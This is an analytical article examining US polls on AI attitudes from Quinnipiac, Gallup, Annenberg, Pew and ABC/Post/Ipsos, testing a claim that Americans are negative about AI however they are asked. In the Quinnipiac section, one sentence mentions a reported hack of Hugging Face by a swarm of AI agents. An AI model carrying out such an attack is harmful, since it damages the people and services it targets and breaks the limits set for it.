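A few years ago, a similar coincidence suggested instead that familiarity improves people's opinions of AI. When the "more harm" share fell in 2024, Gallup's Stephanie Marken said in a statement published by Bentley University (2024) that concern had decreased as Americans became more familiar with AI. In 2025, when trust was rising, Bentley University reported a suggestion from Mareike Möhlmann, who teaches information systems there, that exposure and use were making people more trusting. Trust then fell while familiarity kept growing. Familiarity has probably risen throughout, so it will coincide with any trend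 in opinion, whether up or down.

Comparing individuals gives a different result from comparing years. In 2024, people who said they knew more about AI were generally less concerned about its effects. Those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable were no less likely than other adults to say AI does more harm than good, but 22% of them said it does more good, compared with 13% of other adults. Heavy users in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey were also less negative. These results don't show that knowledge makes people like AI, because people who like a technology are more inclined to read about it and use it. Enthusiasts may have learned about AI early and by choice, while more reluctant people learned about it later, when it appeared at work or in their children's homework.

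Gallup's measure is also a self-rating, and people can feel more knowledgeable after a year of news about layoffs and data centres without having learned much about how AI works. Such news could also make them more negative about AI. To separate these explanations, Gallup would need to interview the same panel members twice and check whether those who felt more knowledgeable the second time had also turned more negative than the rest. Even then, it would need to consider what they had learned and where.

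## Quinnipiac: harm in daily life, and why people use what they distrust

Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, but the Quinnipiac University Poll uses a forced choice, a question with no middle answer. In March 2026, its interviewers phoned 1,397 adults and asked whether AI "will do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in their day-to-day lives. Fifty-five percent expected more harm, 34% expected more good, and 11% gave no opinion.

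The question didn't offer "don't know" as an answer, so people with no opinion had to volunteer that, and more would probably have done so if it had been offered. Later in the same call, Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. This time it offered "don't know enough about it to say", and 46% chose that. That question is harder because few people know who leads AI development, but some of the 55% and the 34% were probably only leaning one way. Many were also predicting the effects of something they hardly notice yet, since 47% said AI currently affects their daily lives only a little or not at all.

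Quinnipiac has put the question three times. All figures are percentages except the number of adults and the lead.

| Field dates | Adults | More harm | More good | No opinion | Lead of "more harm" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–7 April 2025 | 1,562 | 44 | 38 | 18 | 6 |
| 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 | 55 | 34 | 11 | 21 |
| 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 | 53 | 34 | 13 | 19 |

The lead in 2025 was barely distinguishable from a tie. Quinnipiac reported a margin of error of 2.5 points that year, which is correct for a simple random sample of that size but omits the design effect included in the 2026 margins. A similar design effect would raise the margin to about 3 points, and the margin on the lead to nearly 6. If Roser had made his chart in the spring of 2025, this survey would have supported his claim only weakly.

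Roser uses the March 2026 result, although he takes his figure on human survival from the September poll. The lead in September was 2 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes several security breaches between the two polls, including a July hack of the AI model host Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents. People may have worried about these events without expecting them to affect their own daily lives.

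### Who turned negative

Between April 2025 and March 2026 the "more harm" share rose by 11 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 7 and the "more good" share fell by 4. Quinnipiac called different people each time, so these totals don't show how individuals changed their minds. The simplest account is that 7 of the 11 points came from people who previously had no opinion, and 4 from people who previously expected more good. The totals would fit equally well if all 11 points came from people without an opinion and some who had expected more good became undecided, or if all 11 came from people who had expected more good and some without an opinion came to expect more good.

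A more realistic guess is that people who made up their minds during the year split about as everyone else had in 2025, by 44 to 38. They would then have added a little under 4 points to "more harm", and people changing sides would have added the other 7. Among people who picked a side, "more harm" rose from 54% to 62%, which also shows a real shift.

The results for separate groups suggest where the shift happened.

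| Group | More harm / more good, April 2025, % | More harm / more good, March 2026, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household income under $50,000 | 59 / 26 | 60 / 26 |
| $50,000–100,000 | 46 / 36 | 55 / 38 |
| $100,000–200,000 | 37 / 49 | 55 / 37 |
| Over $200,000 | 30 / 60 | 41 / 52 |
| Blue-collar workers | 54 / 29 | 59 / 32 |
| White-collar workers | 36 / 52 | 50 / 43 |
| People who feel they know a great deal about AI | 31 / 58 | 54 / 40 |

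The poorest households' views hardly changed, because they were already negative. Views changed most among people who had been positive: households earning $100,000 to $200,000, white-collar workers and people who feel they know a great deal about AI. The last group contained only about 200 people in each poll, so its shares could be off by about 9 points, but the 23-point rise in its share answering "more harm" is too large to be chance. Only households earning more than $200,000 still expected more good than harm.

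One possible reason is that AI now looks like a threat to office work. The share of white-collar workers worried that AI could make their own jobs obsolete rose from 25% to 32%, and the share of blue-collar workers from 20% to 22%. These figures fit that explanation, but with roughly 300 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Question order may also have contributed to the rise. Judging by Quinnipiac's numbering, interviewers in 2025 asked how often people used AI tools, and for what, just before asking about harm and good. In 2026 they had already asked how excited and how concerned people were about AI, and people who have just said they are concerned may want their answer on harm to match. This change is unlikely to explain all of the rise, because Gallup's "more harm" share went up by 8 points over about the same period.

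### Schools and health care

Quinnipiac asked the same forced-choice question about education and health care. In education, 64% expected AI to do more harm than good, up from 54% a year earlier, and 27% expected more good than harm, down from 32%. In the 2025 poll, 83% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would diminish the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves. Quinnipiac's *Americans Want College Students Taught AI but Wary of AI Use* (2026) reports that Americans think it is important for college students to learn how to use AI, but are sceptical about its effect on students' ability to learn.

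On health care, respondents were almost evenly split, with 45% expecting AI to do more harm and 43% more good. The margin of error on that gap is about 6 points, so the poll can't show which view is more common. Men and women differed sharply, with men expecting more good by 51% to 36% and women expecting more harm by 53% to 35%. The health care result makes "no matter how you ask" too strong a claim, even for Roser's own five surveys.

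In 2025 Quinnipiac had asked about "medical advances" instead of "health care", and 59% expected more good than harm, while 24% expected more harm. An advance is by definition an improvement, while health care also includes waiting rooms, bills and insurers, so the two results aren't evidence of a collapse in confidence. People can hope that AI will find new drugs and still not want it to decide who pays for them. In the same poll, 71% were uncomfortable with an AI tool screening health insurance claims.

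Quinnipiac also asked what people would rely on if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Eighty-one percent wanted both an AI and a human, 14% a human alone and 3% the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this as a sign of how little people trust AI. Distrust may be part of the reason, but people who fully believed the tool was more accurate than a human could still reasonably want a doctor to check for the occasional mistake, since they weren't told that it was more accurate than the two together.

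### Concerned and excited at once

Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement in one answer, but Quinnipiac asked about each separately in March 2026. Eighty percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 35% were very or somewhat excited.

The shares of adults who are excited and who are concerned about AI add up to 115%, so at least 15% are both. The true figure is probably higher, and could be as high as 35% if everyone who is excited is also concerned. Quinnipiac has not published the share who gave both answers.

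People who feel they know a great deal about AI are more likely to have mixed feelings. Among them, 79% were concerned and 44% were excited, so at least 23% were both. Half were *very* concerned, a larger share than in any group who said they knew less. Among people who said they know hardly anything, 12% were excited.

Pew puts excitement and concern on a single scale, so someone who is somewhat excited and very concerned has to answer "more concerned", and the result doesn't show their excitement. Roser's statement that few Americans are enthusiastic still holds, because only 6% told Quinnipiac they were very excited, while 38% were very concerned. But his chart doesn't show the fairly large group who are mildly excited.

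Since 80% of adults were concerned about AI and 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, at least a quarter were concerned but did not expect more harm than good.

### Use without much trust

In March 2026, 51% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about. Fewer had used them to write something (28%), for school or work projects (27%), to analyse data (27%) or to create images (24%). One in five had sought medical advice from AI, 15% personal advice and 5% companionship.

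Only 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. Another 49% trusted it only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. At least 30% of adults have therefore used AI for research without trusting its information most of the time. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking".

Using AI while distrusting it is less contradictory than it seems, partly because the question on use covers anyone who has ever tried AI for research, including people who tried it once and were disappointed. People also consult many other sources they only partly trust, such as online reviews or neighbours, and check what matters. A year earlier, O'Neill had described much the same trust figures as healthy scepticism. Even among people who used AI very often in 2025, 43% trusted its information most or almost all of the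 time and 55% did not.

Trust was about the same in both years, while the share using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%. Part of that rise may come from a change in how Quinnipiac asked. In 2025 it first asked how often people used tools "such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot", and counted the 33% who answered "never" as not having used AI for anything. In 2026 it read everyone the list of activities they might have used AI for. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT but reads the AI summaries on a search engine could have counted as a non-user in 2025 and a user in 2026.

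### Fewer jobs, but not one's own

A similar gap appears on employment. Seventy percent of adults thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, but only 30% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that it could make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21%. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, suggested that people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out.

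Some workers are probably too confident, but both answers can be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be correct, and so would the nine in ten workers who expected to keep theirs. AI could also hurt workers without making their jobs obsolete, if employers hired fewer people or raised wages more slowly. Quinnipiac asked the second question only of people with jobs, who were 63% of the sample, so it left out students and people looking for work, who depend most on new openings.

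### The argument from use

One objection to the polls is that people who keep choosing AI tools may approve of AI, whatever they tell an interviewer. Using a product takes time and sometimes money, while answering a survey requires no such commitment. Economists call this idea revealed preference, meaning that what people choose is better evidence of what they want than what they say. The headline of Gault (2026), *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, comes close to this argument by using "love" to refer to use.

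The best evidence for this comes from Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, which broke down answers to its question on daily life by how often people used AI tools.

| Use of AI tools, April 2025 | Share of adults, % | More good, % | More harm, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very often | 16 | 74 | 17 |
| Sometimes | 25 | 50 | 33 |
| Rarely | 26 | 28 | 56 |
| Never | 33 | 20 | 57 |

Use and approval clearly go together. But few adults used AI very often, and 59% used it rarely or never, so use across the whole population was little evidence of confidence in AI. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, compared several surveys and web traffic data and estimated that about a third of Americans actively use AI, a third use it occasionally and a third never do. If choices reveal preferences, choosing to use AI only occasionally or never should count as well.

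Using AI could lead people to trust it, or people who already trust AI could be using it more. Gallup's findings on knowledge of AI leave the direction of cause similarly unclear. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that this is the biggest unanswered question in Gallup's international data, where frequent users also trust AI more and worry less.

The trend also counts against the argument. Use grew, which would have brought more positive answers if the 2025 pattern had held, but the "more good" share fell by 4 points. Unless the changed questions explain all of the growth in use, people at some levels of use must have become more negative without giving up the tools.

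Critics of the argument also point out that people use AI for reasons other than approval. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman accepts that many people use large language models voluntarily, but he thinks many ordinary people dislike AI because they feel it is being forced on them. For example, an employer may expect them to use it, or a company may add it to software they already use.

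Pressure from employers can explain only part of why people use AI they distrust. In March 2026, 32% of employed people, including half of white-collar workers, used AI to help them do their jobs. Those workers were about 20% of all adults, while 51% of adults had used AI for research, so at least three in ten had used it for research but not for a job. Some of them may have been students under similar pressure, but curiosity and convenience seem a better explanation for most.

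A better reply is that a tool can be useful to each person who uses it and still have bad effects that no single user can prevent. A student may use a chatbot because it saves an evening's work, and still think education would be better off if nobody had one. If the student refused to use it, they would have to do the extra work and education would be no different. Pew's results fit this view, since more people expect AI to be bad for society than for themselves.

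But this reply doesn't fully cover Quinnipiac's main question, which is about people's *own* daily lives. Sixty-nine percent of adults had used AI and 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so at least 24% were in both groups. It seems odd to keep using something that makes your own life worse.

The likely explanation is that companies and other people, rather than the people affected, choose to use much of the AI in daily life. Before asking its questions, Quinnipiac describes AI as technology that lets computers do human tasks, including "making decisions". In 2025, 64% of adults were uncomfortable with an AI tool screening job applications, and in March 2026, 28% had shared a video that they later found out was AI-generated. Giving up ChatGPT wouldn't protect anyone from an insurer's software or a fake video. When people use a particular tool, that is good evidence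 they find it worth their time, but using a chatbot less is not a way to express a view on how fast companies should develop the next one.

### Company leaders, safety standards and pace

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. Three percent had a lot of trust, 21% had some, 29% had little and 45% had none. The combined 74% with little or no trust is close to the share who told Gallup in May that they had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly.

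People also seem to be forming firmer views of who is behind AI. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who thought AI development is led by people or organisations that do not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%. In each survey, only 5% felt represented.

Large majorities want outside checks on AI companies. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, but that figure isn't very informative, because "guardrails" sounds sensible and the question mentions no downside. Support for requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" is a better test, and it was still 86%, with 9% opposed. Gallup has found similar support for keeping rules on AI safety and data security, with at least 79% in favour among Democrats,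 Republicans and independents.

Quinnipiac then offered four options for what US companies should do about the pace of AI development. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% or so chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll, published in October, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 27% thought the pace was about right. That 64% is 13 points below the 77% who chose stopping or slowing down in Quinnipiac's poll, which is no surprise given how much the questions differ. Both polls found a clear majority for slower development.

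How much people would give up for a slowdown is less certain. In the September poll, 77% wanted American companies to slow down or stop, and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least 46% of adults want both. Claims Journal rightly notes that the poll leaves unclear which they would put first. If people had to choose, probably fewer than 77% would support slowing down.

### Roser's advice to the industry

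These answers support the first half of Roser's closing advice. Trust is low, and people have fairly specific complaints. In March, 76% said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. To the public, "taking concerns seriously" probably includes openness, outside checks and less hurry.

Roser also implies that the industry has not been serious enough so far, but Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of companies at the forefront of AI have themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has promised to slow development of the most advanced models. On 29 September, two days after Quinnipiac finished its interviews, President Trump announced an agreement in which technology executives accepted voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments and stricter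 internal controls.

The agreement partly meets what people told Quinnipiac they wanted, but 86% supported *requiring* companies to meet independent standards, and this deal takes the place of new federal rules. It relies on companies to regulate themselves, although three quarters of the public have little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Roser's criticism seems fair on this point, but the poll was too early to measure what people thought of the deal.

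Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews in which an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. The interviews give far more detail than a phone poll can. But chatbot users are a poor guide to the wider public's worries, because people who use AI often are much more positive about it than others, and the interviews could not include Americans who never use it.

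No poll so far has tested whether more serious attention would earn trust. Some people blame the industry's warnings for the public's fear. Krugman argues that companies realised too late that predicting devastation from their own technology would cause a backlash. He quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who criticised companies for announcing that all white-collar jobs are gone and that AI could be a weapon, while planning to use "all the power to build data centers". If they are right, a company that talks more about the dangers, however sincerely, could make people more afraid without making them trust it more.

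After the September poll, Triantoro said the industry "needs to give people a reason to welcome AI". Triantoro emphasizes benefits while Roser emphasizes concerns, and companies may need to address both. They already face a practical problem where they need local consent. The share of Americans who oppose building an AI data centre in their own community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. In March, opponents most often chose the cost of electricity from Quinnipiac's list of reasons.

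## Annenberg: the effect on the country over ten years

Quinnipiac asks about people's own daily lives, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center asks whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years will be very positive, somewhat positive, equally positive and negative, somewhat negative or very negative. Roser used the June and July 2026 wave, in which 39% of the 1,320 respondents expected a negative impact and 18% a positive one. Negative answers led by 21 points, as they did in Quinnipiac's March survey, although both of Annenberg's shares were 16 points smaller.

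Two people who both expect AI to cause layoffs at first and cure diseases later might still give different answers about its overall effect over ten years. But the exact horizon seems to matter little. In February, while Annenberg's earlier wave was under way, Pew Research Center asked about the next 20 years. Its results, in *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), are within 2 points of Annenberg's on the positive, negative and middle answers.

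### Little change between spring and summer

Annenberg Public Policy Center publishes the two waves side by side. The earlier one ran from 17 February to 20 March, with 1,330 people.

| Expected impact on the United States | February–March, % | June–July, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very positive | 7 | 8 |
| Somewhat positive | 11 | 10 |
| Equally positive and negative | 32 | 35 |
| Somewhat negative | 20 | 18 |
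| Very negative | 22 | 21 |
| Not sure or no answer | 9 | 8 |

The total negative share fell from 42% to 39%, or by 2.4 points before rounding. The middle answer rose by 3 points and the positive share by 1. None of these changes exceeds the margin of error of 3.5 points. The margin for the difference between two separate samples of this size is even larger, about 3.5 × √2, or 4.9 points, because chance affects both.

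Annenberg surveyed 1,241 people in both waves. Comparing each person's two answers is a more sensitive test because it removes chance differences between the samples. The negative share in this group fell by 1.4 points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, so there is still no clear change. Roser's choice of the newer wave didn't help his case, because the negative lead was 25 points in the earlier wave, in the spring.

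Steady totals could hide many people changing their minds in opposite directions. Annenberg checked this by correlating people's answers in the two waves. A correlation of 1 would mean the first answer predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean it didn't help predict it. The correlation was 0.64, about the same as for how often people said they had used AI (0.66). Most people don't seem to be making up a forecast on the spot, though many changed their answer by a step or two in four months. The calculation leaves out about 150 people, presumably because they were unsure in at least one wave.

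Roser describes the respondents as US adults, but Annenberg interviews only citizens. Leaving out noncitizens can't have produced the negative lead. Even if they were a tenth of all adults and all answered positively, negative answers would still lead by about 9 points. *Institutions of Democracy National Panel* (Su, Boote and Olzinski, 2024) explains how the research company SSRS recruited the panel from random addresses. It also lists more weighting traits than the topline, including voter registration, civic engagement, population density and the 2020 vote.

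### People who use AI often

No group in Annenberg's topline expects more good than harm for the country, but frequent users come close. In the summer, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative impact, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of those who had used it many times or almost every day. The same share of these heavy users, 29%, expected a positive impact. This tie may be partly due to chance, since in the spring the share of heavy users expecting a negative impact was 11 points higher than the share expecting a positive one.

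The difference between users and non-users remains after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). How much people had heard about AI made no difference to their outlook once Annenberg accounted for their use of it. This is another reason to doubt that learning about AI turns people against it, though here too the direction of cause is unclear.

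The share of people who said they had used AI at least a few times in the past month fell from 67% to 59% between the waves, a bigger drop than chance would explain. Quinnipiac and Pew, by contrast, have found use growing over longer periods. The share of non-users rose most among people aged 65 and over, so school holidays are probably not the reason.

### Thirteen areas of life

Annenberg also used the same scale to ask about particular areas, seven in the spring and six others in the summer. Figures are percentages, except the lead, which is in percentage points. A minus sign means positive answers were ahead.

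| Area | Wave | Positive | Equal | Negative | Not sure | Lead of negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical research and discoveries | Spring | 57 | 18 | 16 | 10 | −41 |
| Effectiveness of government | Spring | 24 | 28 | 31 | 17 | 7 |
| Education and skills | Summer | 29 | 25 | 40 | 7 | 11 |
| The economy | Spring | 19 | 26 | 38 | 17 | 19 |
| Creative arts | Spring | 22 | 24 | 43 | 10 | 21 |
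| Household utility costs | Spring | 14 | 22 | 38 | 26 | 24 |
| Mental health and well-being | Spring | 17 | 21 | 48 | 14 | 31 |
| Environment | Summer | 15 | 22 | 48 | 15 | 33 |
| US–China relations | Spring | 5 | 22 | 43 | 30 | 38 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | Summer | 12 | 27 | 51 | 9 | 39 |
| Employment and jobs | Summer | 12 | 23 | 58 | 7 | 46 |
| Children's safety online | Summer | 11 | 16 | 61 | 12 | 50 |
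| Personal privacy and data security | Summer | 6 | 17 | 69 | 8 | 63 |

Annenberg concludes that people are most negative about the areas closest to their own lives. The results for privacy, children and jobs fit that, but utility bills and education are also part of people's daily lives and are in the less negative half of the table. Relations with China are remote from most people's lives, yet hardly anyone expects AI to improve them. Pew's results also suggest the opposite of Annenberg's conclusion, since people expect AI to be less bad for themselves than for society.

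The spring topline from the Annenberg Public Policy Center words the China item as "Relations between the United States and China", but the August topline lists the same figures under "U.S. competition with China". These are different subjects, since someone who thinks an AI race will make the two governments more hostile could also think the United States will win it. The spring document generally gives the fuller wording, so it is probably closer to what people read. Three in ten weren't sure, the highest share for any of the areas.

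In the spring, 41% of respondents with a job were at least somewhat worried about losing it or having their hours cut because of AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). That is more than the 30% in Quinnipiac's March poll, which asked only about jobs becoming obsolete.

Americans are pessimistic about twelve of the thirteen areas, but that count depends heavily on which areas the pollster picks. The negative lead averages 14 points across the seven areas from the spring and 40 points across the six from the summer, although the overall forecast barely moved. A list that included weather forecasting or household chores, both fairly popular in Pew's surveys, would look more hopeful.

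### Hope for medicine

In the spring, 57% of adults expected AI to be good for medical research, but only 17% expected it to be good for the country. So at least 40% expected it to be good for medical research but did not expect it to be good for the country. At least 26% expected AI to harm the country but not medical research.

These answers are consistent. Someone who foresees better drugs, fewer jobs, less privacy and less reliable news has good reason to forecast a negative or at best mixed effect on the country. The general question also doesn't mention medicine, so people may not think of it when they answer.

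Americans are hopeful mostly about AI in research, and less so when questions concern patients more directly. Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2023, since updated) includes an August 2024 question on medical care. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, asked about patients' health and about people's own doctors.

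| Question | Source | Positive, % | Negative, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impact on medical research and discoveries over 10 years | Annenberg, spring 2026 | 57 | 16 |
| Impact on medical care over 20 years | Pew, August 2024 | 44 | 19 |
| Better or worse health for patients if AI helps with diagnosis and treatment | Pew, June 2026 | 37 | 36 |
| Comfortable or uncomfortable with AI in one's own diagnosis and treatment | Pew, June 2026 | 30 | 60 |

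Some of the decline may come from the wording, since "discoveries", like Quinnipiac's "medical advances", sound good in themselves. The surveys were also up to two years apart, but Yam and colleagues report that views on patients' health have hardly changed since 2022, so a general turn against medical AI is unlikely to be the main reason. People are also more open to AI in medicine when a human checks its work: 78% would accept AI translating for a patient, but only 26% would accept it without a final human review.

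### What this does to "no matter how you ask"

Annenberg's panel was strongly positive about medical research, which is a much clearer exception to Roser's title than Quinnipiac's near-tie on health care. The Annenberg result comes from the spring wave, though, not the one in his chart. Pew's result on patients' health is another tie, from the same 3,488 people as the result at the top of his chart.

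The title is much easier to defend as a claim about AI in general, the subject of all five of Roser's questions. One result that is harder to reconcile with it comes from *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey in which 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person and 35% agreed that it will make life worse. That question is nearly a general one, but "in science and technology" makes people think of laboratories, where Annenberg also found them hopeful about AI. In the Wisconsin survey, 70% also agreed that such uses will have harmful unintended outcomes and 52% that they will have valuable ones, so at least a fifth expected both.

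CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar mixture from September 2026, with optimism about scientific advances and more pessimism than optimism overall.

### Regulation

In the spring, 65% of people told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said it had done too much. In the summer, 68% said too little, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

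The answers depend heavily on what people expect from AI. The table uses the spring wave and leaves out people who were not sure of AI's impact.

| Expected impact on the United States | People | Too little, % | About right, % | Too much, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very positive | 84 | 43 | 53 | 4 |
| Somewhat positive | 154 | 47 | 46 | 8 |
| Equally positive and negative | 420 | 57 | 36 | 6 |
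| Somewhat negative | 264 | 79 | 14 | 6 |
| Very negative | 292 | 83 | 5 | 12 |

Annenberg points out that the most optimistic are the only group in which a majority (53%) thinks the current level of regulation is about right. That group has 84 people, so each share could be off by up to about 14 points, and the true figure may be below half. The 40-point difference between the most pessimistic and the most optimistic is far too large to be chance.

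Few optimists think the government has gone too far. People can be optimistic about AI and still want limits on it, and some may be optimistic partly because they expect the government to act. At least 23% of adults said "too little" without expecting a negative impact, so the 65% is not the share of people who are against AI.

The question also doesn't mention any particular rule or its cost. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% weren't sure. Many people who want more regulation may not have thought much about what it should be. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough and 13% said it was.

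### Data centres

Opinion did change on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI systems run on. In the spring, 49% of people opposed building new ones in their area, 21% supported it and 30% did neither. By the summer, opposition had risen to 61% and support had fallen to 14%. The 12-point rise in opposition is far outside the margin of error, and it was slightly larger among people who answered both times. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%.

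Growing dislike of AI can't be the main cause, since the same people's forecasts for AI hardly moved. Annenberg notes that protesters had rallied against construction in dozens of states, and that New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. People may have learned from such news what a data centre would mean for their town. Heavy users of AI were also about as opposed (60%) as people who never used it (64%), though the heavy users were much less negative about AI's effect on the country.

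The reasons people give are mostly local too. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of opponents, answering in their own words, mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Others mentioned pollution, traffic or higher bills, and relatively few objected to AI itself. Quinnipiac read opponents a list of possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs and 64% chose water use. These figures are higher partly because a list includes reasons that people wouldn't have thought of themselves.

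Gallup's poll, which overlapped with Annenberg's spring wave, found 71% opposed to a local data centre, compared with 49% in Annenberg's survey. Much of the difference comes from Annenberg's middle answer, "neither". Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and about 73% in Gallup's. Strong opposition was also higher in Gallup's poll, at 48% compared with 31%. The middle answer doesn't explain this, since people with strong views would rarely choose it. Some people may have answered Gallup more strongly because it asked specifically about data centres for AI, while Annenberg's question mentioned only "new data centers".

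## ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos: good or bad for society, and for you

The most recent of Roser's five surveys uses a forced choice, as Quinnipiac's does, but also measures how strongly people hold their opinion. In October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults on Ipsos's random panel whether AI is good or bad for society, on a scale from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% chose an answer on the bad side and 42% chose one on the good side. Only about 1% gave no answer, so nearly all the people who were unsure, or who saw both good and bad, picked a side.

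Respondents were also asked whether AI is good or bad for them personally. In the table, the shares for milder answers are the totals minus the shares for extreme answers.

| Answer | For society, % | For you personally, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 2 | 3 |
| Good, but not extremely | 40 | 47 |
| Bad, but not extremely | 40 | 34 |
| Extremely bad | 17 | 15 |
| All good | 42 | 50 |
| All bad | 57 | 49 |

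### A tie on the personal question

The 50% and 49% are a tie, because the margin of error on the gap between them is about 4 points. Several questions in the survey went to only half of the sample, and if the personal question was one of them, the margin is larger. ABC News writes that Americans are "more likely to say AI is good for them personally". The share who said so was 8 points higher than the share who said AI is good for society, but the survey can't show that more people find AI good for themselves than bad.

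This result, from one of Roser's own five surveys, is an exception to "no matter how you ask." It concerns AI in general, unlike the results on health care and medical research. It differs from the same survey's result in his chart mainly in whom AI is good or bad for.

It is a narrow exception, because a tie is not a positive result and other pollsters' personal questions still come out negative. Quinnipiac's question in Roser's chart, for example, is about people's own daily lives, and "more harm" led by 21 points in March. But Quinnipiac asks what AI *will* do, and someone who finds a chatbot useful today may expect worse from it later.

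In February, Pew Research Center asked about AI's effect on people personally over 20 years, and negative answers led positive ones by 8 points. Another 46% answered "equally positive and negative" or "not sure". If Ipsos's respondents felt as Pew's did, having to choose a side moved about 27 of those 46 points to "good" and 18 to "bad". That would mean people without a firm opinion lean somewhat towards thinking AI is good for them, which a question with a middle answer doesn't reveal. The comparison is rough because the surveys were eight months apart and asked about different periods.

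### Strong feelings

Equal shares of respondents, 40% each, said AI was mildly good or mildly bad for society, so the 15-point lead for "bad" comes entirely from the extreme answers. About three in ten of those who called AI bad called it extremely bad, while one in twenty of those who called it good called it extremely good.

The personal question shows the same imbalance. "Good" led by 13 points among milder answers, and "bad" led by 12 among extreme ones. The tie therefore depends on counting every answer equally. If an extreme answer counts double, "bad" leads by 64 to 53. Doubling is arbitrary, but Roser is right that strong feelings about AI are mostly negative, even when people are asked about its effect on them.

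The wording of the answers partly determines how lopsided those feelings look. "Extremely good" is strong praise for any technology. In Annenberg's summer survey, 8% chose "very positive" and 21% chose "very negative", a much smaller ratio than 2% to 17%.

### Why people rate AI as better for themselves

The share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones is 16 points higher on the question about AI's effect on people personally than on the one about society. The gap is the same in Pew's February survey, even though only Pew offered a middle answer.

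Other polls also found people more positive about AI's effect on their own lives than on society. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* reports a late-2025 survey of voters in which 50% called AI good in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society. The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) found that about two in five Americans expected AI to hurt society more than help it. According to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, 30% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans expected AI to hurt them personally more than help them.

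People often rate their own situation better than the general one on subjects unrelated to AI. In the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances in late 2023, 72% of adults said they were doing at least okay financially, but only 22% rated the national economy as good or excellent. The psychologist Neil Weinstein reported in 1980 that students thought they were more likely than their classmates to own a home one day and less likely to develop a drinking problem. In a 2025 AP-NORC poll, 69% of Americans said the country was heading in the wrong direction and 30% said the right one. Some of the 57% who call AI bad for society may be expressing that general pessimism about the country.

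The most detailed evidence about AI comes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey that also asked whether AI in science will make life better or worse. For *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults how risky and how beneficial AI will be for society, the average American and themselves. The table gives the share who chose one of the top two of five answers.

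| AI will be | For society, % | For the average American, % | For you personally, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly or very risky | 48.6 | 34.7 | 24.1 |
| Mostly or very beneficial | 25.5 | 22.7 | 25.3 |

The difference is almost entirely about risk. People see about as much benefit for themselves as for society, but only half as many see a large risk to themselves as to society. On the personal question, risk and benefit are nearly equal, much like the 49% and 50% in the October survey. Eom and colleagues don't describe the online panel they used as randomly recruited, so the exact shares are less reliable than those of Pew or Ipsos. That matters less when comparing answers from the same people.

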